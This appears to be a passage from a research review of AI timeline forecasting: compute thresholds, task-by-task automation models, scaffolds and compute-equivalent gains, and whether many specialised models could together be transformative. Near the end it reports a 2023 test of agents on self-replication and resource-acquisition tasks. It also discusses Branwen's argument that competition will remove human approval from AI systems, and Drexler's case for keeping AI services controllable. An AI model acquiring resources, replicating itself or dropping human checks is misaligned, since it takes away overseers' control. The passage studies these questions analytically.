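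A forecast based on a single model is informative once the forecaster commits to particular inputs and gives evidence for them. Cotra published her figure for algorithmic progress, so others could measure the real rate and find out where she had gone wrong. They could not have done this with a vaguer forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that putting the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her calculation brings its date forward from 2043 to 2030.

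The single-model assumption is harder to correct in this way. Cotra could estimate R₁ because she could compare the model to the brain, a single system that does everything she required of the model. There is no such comparison between the brain and a dozen narrow models, or a mediocre model with an excellent scaffold. A forecaster who replaces R₁ with R* keeps the inequality but can no longer use the brain to put a number on it, and has to estimate the compute needed for the less demanding route from what AI systems can do.

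## The case for forecasting automation task by task

Cotra's calculation estimates when developers will be able to afford to train a transformative model. An AI slightly below that standard might do a third of the world's office work and help design its own successor, but it would not change her forecast date. Some forecasters therefore replace the single threshold with a separate compute requirement for each task, and forecast how much of the world's work AI could do in each year. They still agree with Cotra that training compute largely sets the pace of progress.

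Let f(C) be the share of tasks that AI can perform when its capability is C, measured in effective compute (FLOP adjusted for improvements in algorithms). In Cotra's forecast, f is in effect a step function that jumps at R₀. In a task-by-task forecast, f rises gradually with C, and the forecaster has to estimate how steeply.

### Davidson's two requirements

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the training compute needed for two levels of automation. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP to train, and AI able to perform all of them would take 10³⁶. He calls the ratio between the two the effective FLOP gap. Here it is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

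A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that uses the human brain, so even a plumber's work includes some. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it "readily", meaning that firms would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computation to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people doing the task.

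Davidson's proxy for capability is the effective compute in the largest training run, the same product that Cotra compares with R₀. His summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that he interpolates between his two points. If the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform rises evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 60% with a run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP. It would reach half at about 3 × 10³³, roughly 300 times less than full automation takes. Davidson thinks AI may already be having a roughly transformative effect when it automates half of cognitive tasks.

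He acknowledges that his evidence on the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparing people's brain sizes and IQ scores suggests about two. If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five. But firms often have to redesign a job before they can automate part of it. An AI good enough to be worth that trouble may not be far from one that can do the whole job, in which case the gap is small and the slope is close to Cotra's step.

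Davidson's best guess is that the gap is four orders of magnitude. Developers could cross one fairly quickly by devoting a larger fraction of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. After that, he estimates that spending, hardware and software together would add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the other three would take seven or eight years. His full simulation includes more obstacles and gives about 12 years if AI does nothing to speed up its own development. When the simulation lets AI take over research tasks as it becomes capable of them, the time falls to about five years. Across 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median is about three years, and the middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

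AI raises output before it can do every task because people can move to the tasks that remain. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With abundant AI labour, the factor could be as high as 1/(1 − x)³, based on Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between two and eight. The same applies to research on chips and algorithms, so each stage of automation makes the next arrive sooner.

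| Compute to perform all cognitive tasks (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Transformative AI by Cotra's method | Full automation in Davidson's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The last column has the harder target, so the table understates the difference between the methods. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending, with other factors reducing it. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶, a wider gap brings full automation forward, because the first useful systems need less compute and start contributing to research earlier.

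These dates now look late, since measured growth rates bring the simulation's date forward to about 2030.

### One AI or many narrow ones

Davidson says in a footnote that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks could be "one generally capable AI, or many narrow AIs working together", and that his simulation fits the second interpretation better. To see why, suppose every task i has its own model, which takes rᵢ to train. A developer whose largest affordable run is C can then train a model for any task with rᵢ ≤ C, and f(C) is the share of tasks that meet this condition. A single general model that could do the same tasks would give the same curve.

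Davidson's forecast does not have a single threshold, but the top of its range is still an estimate of the compute needed for one model. He takes his distribution for the full requirement from Cotra's report and raises it by a factor of ten, since automating every cognitive task is more demanding than being transformative. Cotra's distribution is largely about a single model comparable to a brain. Davidson also compares GPT-2 with GPT-3, and larger brains with smaller ones, all of which are general systems. If a narrow model can do a task with a hundredth of the compute that a general model would need, his curve predicts the automation of that task too late.

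Davidson does relax the requirement in another way, by letting extra computation at runtime make up for less training. He estimates that by the time developers could train the 10³⁶ model, they would have enough computation to run about ten trillion copies of it. They could use some of that computation to have a less capable model generate many answers and choose the best. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

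### Training and running compute in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds the same slope into a model of the whole economy. Davidson assumed that investment would jump once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. In GATE, investment responds to the value of automation, because a hypothetical planner chooses in each period how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital.

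The automation curve is

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C₀) / Δ, for C between C₀ and T.

T is the effective compute at which AI can perform every task. Automation begins to rise at C₀ = T / 10^Δ, where Δ is the gap between C₀ and T in orders of magnitude. Below C₀, the automated share stays at f₀, its starting value, which Epoch AI infers from current spending on computation. Users can set T and Δ themselves, and a Δ close to zero turns the gradual rise back into a step.

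C has two parts, training and inference:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m).

C_T is what Epoch AI calls the largest training run. The inference multiplier ι is how many times its normal computation the AI may use on a task. The parameter m, between about 1 and 2, is how many orders of magnitude of extra inference substitute for one order of magnitude of extra training.

With illustrative values of f₀ = 10%, T = 10³⁶ and Δ = 4, a training run of 10³³ FLOP allows AI to perform 32.5% of tasks at the normal running cost. If ι can go up to 100 and m is 2, then C is 10³⁴, and the share rises to 55%. The additional tasks cost more to run, up to 100 times as much for the hardest. Running a model for longer can replace only a limited amount of training, though. Epoch AI cites estimates that most individual techniques can replace one or two orders of magnitude of training, and that combinations of them can rarely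 replace more than a few. Beyond that, automating a task takes a bigger training run.

The definition of C_T bears directly on the single-model assumption because, despite its name, C_T is a running total of all the effective compute that the planner devotes to training. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that training budgets grow exponentially, so the latest additions make up most of the total. If the amount devoted to training quadruples every year, three quarters of the total comes from the last year. The approximation gets worse if growth slows, since at 50% a year the last year contributes only a third of the total.

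Because GATE treats the total as one run, it also gives the same result for one run of 10²⁸ FLOP as for ten runs of 10²⁷. If the ten runs are rival companies' attempts at much the same model, GATE overstates what AI can do. If they produce specialised models that complement each other, its estimate might be about right or even too low, but the equation doesn't represent how their abilities combine.

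Epoch AI also assumes that the leading models perform every automated task. It notes that smaller models might do the simple tasks more cheaply but expects this to make little difference, which seems reasonable for running costs. However, GATE cannot represent a case that matters more for forecasting, where a cheap specialised model can do a hard task before the leading general model can.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that full automation comes in 2034 with GATE's median inputs. GATE treats tasks as complements, so even when AI can do 90% of them, output still depends heavily on how quickly people can do the other 10%.

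### From coding to research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on the work of AI companies. Its simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI gets better at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, skills the group calls research taste, until it makes human AI researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself without them. The simulation covers abilities outside AI research only roughly.

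The group again treats capability as effective compute, and in most of its simulations the majority of progress comes from better software. But it estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs without comparing models with the brain. It originally extrapolated time horizons, the lengths of task (in human working time) that agents can complete with a given reliability, as measured by the research organisation METR. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered in December 2025 whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. When he assumed that horizons would grow exponentially, instead of faster than exponentially, his date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034.

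Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also set the requirement using either the leading company's revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They prefer coding uplift. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. His starting figure is a judgement between very different sources. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's employees put theirs at around 4 in a survey.

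In the full simulation, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. Today's uplift and its growth rate determine the curve's position and shape. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three.

Uplift and revenue partly avoid the single-model assumption, because an engineer's speed-up comes from the whole product, including its scaffold and any smaller models it calls, and a company's revenue comes from everything it sells. But the group then relates these figures to a single scale of effective compute. The August version also explicitly simulates the leading model's training run, because a company must train a model before it can benefit from many software improvements.

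The AI Futures Project itself calls it "increasingly fraught" to think of training compute as a single number that determines capability. Instead of effective compute, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. But the simulation converts between the two with a fixed formula that adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The index is easier to compare with published results, but it is still a single number for the leading AI.

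By November the group had revised its forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The August simulation had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

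This was a large error, but the forecasters found it within three months. A forecast of partial automation has consequences that people can measure along the way, unlike a forecast of a single transformative model. Lifland and colleagues could also respond by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In those histories, the median date for the research milestone was February 2027, although simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

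### One order of difficulty

A task-by-task forecast can account for AI abilities that are uneven by human standards. AI may do advanced mathematics before it can reliably book a trip, and the mathematics counts towards automation as soon as AI can do it. Davidson notes that a quite limited AI could automate many tasks.

But Davidson and Epoch AI both put the tasks in a fixed order. In GATE, each task has a position between 0 and 1, and an AI that can do the task at 0.7 can do every task below it. Two AIs with the same effective compute therefore have the same abilities, even if one was trained mainly on medical images and the other mainly on software. Epoch AI acknowledges that real tasks differ in more than one way and that new ones will appear as AI automates the old ones. Neither simulation tracks data separately, so a task with little training data has to count as one that needs more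 compute.

In the earlier example, three companies finish a programming model in 2031, an experiment-designing model in 2034 and a laboratory model in 2036. A task-by-task forecast rightly counts programming as automated from 2031, without waiting for the other two models. But it would date the automation of laboratory work to when the leading training run was large enough for a general model to do it. In the example, a shortage of robot data delayed that work, so the forecast could get 2036 right only by coincidence.

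## The case that agents built around a model break the assumption

Task-by-task forecasts don't use a single threshold, but they still infer what AI can do from one quantity, the effective compute behind the leading model. An agent can improve while that quantity stays the same. Suppose the company with the research AI keeps its model's weights unchanged but rewrites the code that chooses which notes to load each morning. The product may now finish projects that it used to lose track of, but a forecast based on training compute would show no progress because there was no new training run.

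On this view, forecasters are wrong to treat a model alone as the thing that transforms the economy. Anything that does so has to act in the economy, and a model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. Guo and colleagues point out that a model alone does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take, where the system stores long-term notes or how anyone checks the results. They conclude that performance depends on the model and the harness around it together.

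Write Q(C, h) for the performance of an agent whose model took C FLOP to train and whose scaffold is h. If transformative AI needs performance q, the training requirement is

R₀(h) = the smallest C for which Q(C, h) ≥ q.

The requirement then differs for each scaffold, and it falls as people write better ones. Cotra's calculation doesn't include h because she assigned all the computation to one network.

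### How a scaffold adds capability

The most basic mechanism is a loop in which the model acts and sees the result. Instead of having to fix a program correctly in one reply, the model can propose a fix, see any error message when the scaffold runs the program, and try again. This matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If the scaffold catches every failed step and allows one more try, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 88% of the time. This is a favourable case, because real checks miss some errors and a model that has failed at a step once is more likely than usual to fail at it again.

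Some of the gains come from mundane fixes. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to improve another's scaffold by studying its failures. Coding agents often committed their changes too early, which left an empty patch for the grader. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%.

Tools can do calculations that a model does badly and look up facts it never learned. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other programs, including a translation system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of arithmetic, factual knowledge and questions about dates. With a calculator, a model only has to recognise when to multiply, not work out the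 answer. But the translation system hardly improved Toolformer's translations.

An agent can also keep a memory outside the model. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, writes code for simple actions, saves it in a library and reuses it in code for more complicated ones. It accumulates skills without changing the model's weights. This is relevant to Cotra's longest horizons, which she included to allow for learning on the job. A library of saved programs is a crude way to learn, but it takes no training compute.

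Dividing a task into subtasks helps when a model can do each subtask but not the whole task at once. In Parsel, another system Davidson and colleagues describe, a language model outlines a program as a set of functions, each with a plain-language description and tests. A model then writes several versions of each function separately, and ordinary software searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in a programming benchmark. The coding models AlphaCode and Codex, used directly, had solved at most 14.5% on the same benchmark.

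Finally, a scaffold can have the model make many attempts and use a checker to choose among them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker always recognises a success, then k attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 10%, twenty attempts succeed 88% of the time. With p at zero, no number of attempts helps.

In practice, the checker is often the weak part. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on improving constraint models, the formal problem descriptions that a solver program works from. A single attempt improved 64 of 150 test instances. Choosing the best of five attempts improved 101, the best of ten 110 and the best of twenty 106. The gains levelled off at least partly because candidates were selected using only three training instances, which often failed to identify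 the best one. A full agent, which could reason about and repair its mistakes, averaged 102.8, about the same as choosing the best of five independent attempts.

### What a model cannot compute in one pass

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved that a scaffold can do more than bring out abilities that the weights already contain, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Their result, in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, counters an objection that a sceptic could still raise after accepting all this.

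Their example is a network of points joined by one-way links, where the task is to decide whether any path leads from one given point to another. The model only has to look up whether two points have a direct link. The scaffold keeps lists of the points it has reached and those it has yet to explore, and it queries the model until it finds the destination or runs out of points to explore. This always gives the right answer. If the conjecture NL ⊄ TC⁰ holds, a model of fixed depth that reads the whole network and answers immediately, or after a short stretch of reasoning, can't get every case right. The conjecture is that the shallow circuits able to simulate such a model cannot solve every problem in a class that includes this one.

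The proof doesn't cover models that reason at length. In an experiment on arithmetic, Gai and colleagues found that a model trained to write out more steps could match one with a scaffold. The proof also relies on a scaffold that contains a textbook search algorithm, which leaves the model only a lookup at each step, and nobody has such an algorithm for scientific research.

Their experiments bear more directly on the question about training compute. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, competition mathematics problems inside a scaffold that arranges calls to the model in a tree, where some calls propose solutions and others combine them. It got 43.6% right with 85 calls per problem. They then trained the same model on transcripts of those runs to see whether it could learn to match that result in a single pass. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained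 on the same transcripts, closed the gap.

So on these problems, the scaffold helped a little more than doubling the model's size. The result also weakens the idea that developers can always train a scaffold's benefits into the weights, since here that took a larger model, which costs more to train.

### A bureaucracy of model calls

The idea that an arrangement of model calls might supply much of the capability came up early in the debate about Cotra's forecast. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what developers could have built with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much computation (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs). A project that actually used 10²³ FLOP, such as GPT-3 or AlphaStar, could have used 10³⁵.

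He imagined five projects, including these four. OmegaStar is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar trained on thousands of games. Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a simulated world, with shortcuts. Skunkworks evolves engineering designs by testing them in very detailed simulations. Neuromorph simulates a scanned brain, fills in the unknown details at random and selects the variants that work best.

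The remaining project, Amp(GPT-7), is an agent built around a language model. Developers train a model with 10¹⁷ parameters, which takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. The public then writes a library of functions, each of which prompts the model to do one small job, and larger functions call smaller ones. To check an article's facts, one function might split the text into paragraphs, extract the claims from each, search for evidence on every claim and compare the claim with the results. A function that writes articles could then call the fact-checker. Kokotajlo calls this a "chinese-room bureaucracy". The most ambitious version would run continuously, pursue a goal written in a text file and leave notes for itself.

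Next, developers create 50,000 of these bureaucracies, run each for 100 million calls, keep the best, vary them and repeat for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo estimates that this takes about 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP, some fifteen times what the model took to train. (A commenter pointed out that he had counted three times too much computation per token, which makes the estimate too high, and that a realistic call would use far more than one token, which makes it too low.) This computation has no obvious place in a forecast of one training run. It is mostly used to find a better scaffold, yet it happens before anyone uses the product.

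Kokotajlo thought it 90% likely that at least one such project would produce transformative AI within five years. Cotra's distribution implied about 50% for the same amount of compute. Kokotajlo estimated that someone who put the chance at 80% and otherwise agreed with Cotra should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

But Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra about the total computation required, and Amp(GPT-7) is poor evidence that a scaffold could make up for a weak model, because the model at its centre is strong. It takes about a tenth of the 10³⁵ FLOP that Kokotajlo reads as Cotra's median requirement, and he expects it to be superhuman at everything in GPT-3's original tests. He later wrote in a comment that if larger models stopped improving in line with the scaling laws, Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail too. His post also gives no reason to think that 50,000 generations would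 be enough, or that 500 would not.

One review posted under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* argues that asking how much compute an imagined technology would need assumes that building it would be a sensible use of that much compute. This point is close to the cheapest-route argument.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure how much such additions improve a model. Their category, "post-training enhancements", includes tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Each enhancement improves a different benchmark, so they estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement.

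The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's performance. One such enhancement is LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible programs, tests them and has the model reflect on what went wrong. On a coding benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 10.

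| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text from a database | over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
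| LATS | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the enhancements they studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20. They concluded that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pre-training.

Only step-by-step prompting and LATS leave the weights unchanged. Developers fine-tuned the model for the other three, and the verifier is a second set of weights. This hardly matters for a forecast of training compute, because the additional training uses so little. The compute needed to run the system matters more if transformative AI has to work on a large scale. A company with enough chips for a million ordinary copies of a model could run only 12,500 if each needed 80 times as much compute.

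The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method looks good, and a huge gain may only mean that more training does little for that benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on cleaned data and then taking a majority vote gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Their estimate for LATS on a question-answering benchmark rests on very little data. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 there, and LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, so they estimated the gain as 10^(39/15), or about 400.

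The measure cannot be applied when a model without a scaffold cannot do the task. One 2023 agent searched the web for a way to make a chemical, then wrote the code for a laboratory robot to make it. A bare model can't do that however much it is trained, so C′ does not exist. The measure therefore leaves out some of the tasks for which agents matter most.

### From a benchmark gain to a training requirement

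A compute-equivalent gain measures how much more training a bare model would need to match an enhanced one. To decide how far to lower R₀, a forecaster needs to know how much less training an enhanced model would need to match a bare transformative one. The two amounts are the same only if the gain is the same at every scale, so even a precise gain is not enough to determine the change in R₀.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) deals with this problem for training methods by making the gain a function f(C). Training with the better method on C/f(C) FLOP then matches the older method on C. Applied to a scaffold, this gives

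R₀(h) = R₀ / f(R₀).

If R₀ is 10³⁴ FLOP, the forecaster needs to know the gain at that scale, but Davidson and colleagues' examples come from models trained with around 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain could be considerably larger or smaller at 10³⁴ FLOP.

There is some evidence that the benefit of enhancements grows with model size. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often gain more, and that the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) found a similar pattern when it added a guided search over an agent's possible actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of real software issues that agents must fix, the search raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%, but a 4-billion-parameter model's score only from 38.9% to 40.7%. This compares two models on one benchmark, so it is weak evidence about models a billion times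 more expensive to train.

Other estimates cover runtime computation in general, however the scaffold uses it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites work by Epoch AI suggesting that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute can save about two orders of magnitude of training compute. In some cases, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. These savings are larger than most of the gains in the table, but the running costs are also larger.

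If a forecaster could estimate the gain for the tasks that matter, it would enter the basic inequality as another factor on the right:

R₀ ≤ S(Y) × H(Y) × G(Y) × E(Y),

where E(Y) is the gain from the best scaffold available in year Y. Training compute still matters on this account, but it no longer determines capability by itself.

Including E(Y) also changes when a capability can arrive and who can produce it. The threshold no longer has to wait until somebody can afford a bigger or more efficient training run, because a model that fell short in 2031 might be sufficient in 2033 with a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggested that if researchers kept finding enhancements, GPT-4 might one day do much better in some areas with little change to the model. Since most enhancements cost little to develop, the people who develop them need not work for a company that could afford to train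 the model.

### The same model with different scaffolds

The most direct evidence comes from giving one model several scaffolds and seeing which tasks each agent completes. Suppose five agents that use the same model attempt 300 software issues. The best agent solves 150, and together the five solve 180. With the other four scaffolds, the same model therefore solves 30 issues that it misses with the best one.

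Some of that could be luck. If five agents with equally good scaffolds each have a one-in-five chance of solving an issue, at least one of them will solve it 67% of the time. Five runs of a single agent would also solve more issues between them than its best run. And solving all 180 in practice would require a way to pick the right patch for each issue. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024), ten agents that averaged 26.6% on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 such issues, solved 54.3% between them. But when a language model chose among the patches of a group whose best member scored 27.3%, the group reached only 34.3%.

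Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Judging the model by the lower score would underestimate its performance by almost half. *EXPEREPAIR* (2025) reports a similar spread. Its agent, which remembers earlier repairs, solved 57.2% of the same benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an older agent, SWE-agent, solved 33.6% with that model. But the newer agent also called a second model, o4-mini, so the difference isn't due to the scaffold alone.

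Starace's own experiment is more recent and better controlled. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold was a plain loop of reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds.

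That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had a different set of tools, so the way the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap. This matters less for this argument, because the tools are part of the scaffold too.

The effect is small in some comparisons. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points in the same experiment. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) found little difference between two scaffolds on engineering design problems. In *Terminal Agents* (2026), the largest gap between agents was 21.25 points on one benchmark but no more than 7 on another.

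A higher score can also reflect different kinds of improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators separate solving new tasks from solving the same tasks more reliably or with less computation. A rise from 33% to 62.2% could come largely from issues that the model could already fix one time in three. An employer might not care about the distinction, since an agent that succeeds nine times in ten can replace work that an agent with a success rate of three in ten cannot. But if scaffolds mainly improve reliability, they will help much less with tasks that the model never gets right.

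The results show that the same weights can do more with a better scaffold, but not that a good enough scaffold could make any model sufficient. Some of the same evidence counts against that stronger claim. In *SWE-TRACE*, the 4-billion-parameter model with the search scored 40.7%, while the 30-billion-parameter model without it scored 63.5%. In a 2023 test that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers gave four agents tasks related to self-replication and acquiring resources. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

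## The case that many specialised models could be transformative together

A scaffold can send different calls to different models. The company with the research AI could use one model to read papers, another to write code and another to run laboratory equipment. If enough such specialised models covered the work between them, transformative AI could arrive without anyone training a single model that is transformative on its own. By Cotra's formula, this approach might also take less computation if several small networks could do the work of one large one.

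### General capability as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out a detailed version of this idea, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* adds that a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler often uses the example of translation. A good translator may need to know a lot about law, chemistry and history, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Services can also use other services, so one that designs aircraft might call others for airflow, materials and costs.

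No fixed set of services would be general, because people keep wanting new things done. Drexler therefore treats developing new services as a service too. Some systems would work out what a client wants and suggest designs, while others would build, test and upgrade the result. In his account, general intelligence is the ability of the whole collection to extend itself, and no single program needs that ability.

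Drexler expects such a collection to grow out of ordinary research. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and that each step will make later steps faster. AI technology would then improve itself without any one system rewriting its own code, as earlier writers had imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would.

To explain how a collection of services could behave like one general system, Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile, and broader services have bigger tiles. A request goes to the service whose tile it lands on. Software can do this matching by representing tasks and services as lists of numbers and finding the nearest match, much as Alibaba matches customers to billions of products. If a request lands in a gap, a slower service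 trains a new model to fill it. Behind that is an even slower service that uses more resources and researches new training methods. Automating the training of new models could let developers avoid Cotra's longest horizons.

Drexler's case for specialisation is that many bodies of knowledge have little to do with each other. One person can study organic chemistry while another studies financial management, and combining their daily work would achieve little. Someone has to manage the chemical company, but that job needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. He expected the same of AI, where "generality is a challenge, not a default". This was a fair description in early 2019, when separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French.

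By definition, CAIS can do anything that AGI can. Drexler writes that the C in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI. But this definition also makes the idea less useful for forecasting, because it doesn't indicate how much compute the full collection of models would take to train. Drexler does argue that a self-modifying general agent would be harder to build, but his reason is that so many functions would have to fit inside one system, not that it would take more compute to train.

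Drexler still holds this view. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he describes AI as a pool of capabilities that people can combine and direct. One system might start dozens of models on demand for brief tasks. Large projects could work as institutions do now, with some models drafting plans, others assessing them and others carrying out the steps, while people choose between the plans. He concludes that building a unified autonomous agent "seems useless, or worse". Drexler notes that he has to show only that some arrangement of this kind stays under control, whereas his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent. This is a reasonable argument about safety. The cheapest-route argument about when transformative AI will arrive has a similar form, but it also requires the arrangement to be cheaper than the single model.

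### Whether services turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that AI will stay within such bounds. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a reply to Karnofsky's earlier suggestion that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which suggests routes but leaves the driving to people. Much of its reasoning also applies to services that wait for human decisions.

Part of the argument is economic. If half the time a trading system takes is spent waiting for a person to approve each trade, better software can at most double the system's speed. Competitors will therefore remove the person. Customers also tend to want the outcome itself, such as reaching their destination rather than getting excellent directions to it.

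Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem, so it learns more efficiently than a system that learns from whatever data it is given. An agent can also behave as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

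The growth of AI agents since then has favoured Branwen's argument, but an AI system can act by itself whether it contains one model or many. Drexler includes agents among his services, and an autonomous agent could call ten specialised models. Branwen's argument does raise a difficulty about coordination. If competition pushes people out of dividing up the work and checking it, a model has to take over those tasks, and it needs fairly broad competence to do them. A collection of specialised models may therefore need one general model, although that model wouldn't need all the specialists' knowledge.

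### Patchwork AGI

Developers would build Drexler's services deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with a collection of agents that nobody designs as a whole. They define AGI as AI that can perform any task that people routinely can. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general.

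Tomašev and colleagues say that a group of agents can have an ability that no member has. In their example, the group writes a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, and another runs code to analyse trends. A coordinating agent assigns these jobs and writes the summary.

However, the agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. One model with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter could do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model, which would make them easier to coordinate. The case for such a network is a case for better scaffolds, and it is compatible with the single-model assumption. The hypothesis contradicts the assumption only if the agents' skills come from separate training.

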